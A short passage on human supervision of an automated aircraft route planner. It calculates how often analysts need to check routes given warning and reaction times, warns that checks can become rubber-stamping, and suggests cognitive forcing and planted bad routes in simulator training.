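If the aircraft visibly heads for a ring 60 seconds before reaching it, and an analyst needs 15 seconds to understand the problem and change course, the analyst should look at least every 45 seconds. At five seconds a look, this takes 11% of their time. If the first sign comes only 20 seconds before the damage, the analyst has to look every five seconds and can do nothing else. A parallel task is then unsafe unless the machine can protect itself or give an earlier warning. Whether a check could come in time at all is a stricter test than whether checking is worthwhile on average.

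Regular checks can also become a formality. Requiring a decision may help, such as having the analyst mark where the route passes closest to a ring before accepting it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. But it takes time from the parallel task, and people may learn to click through it. A log that shows every check on schedule is therefore not enough evidence that analysts are examining the routes. Trainers should occasionally plant a bad route in the simulator. If analysts approve it as quickly as they approve the good ones, the checks are not protecting the aircraft.
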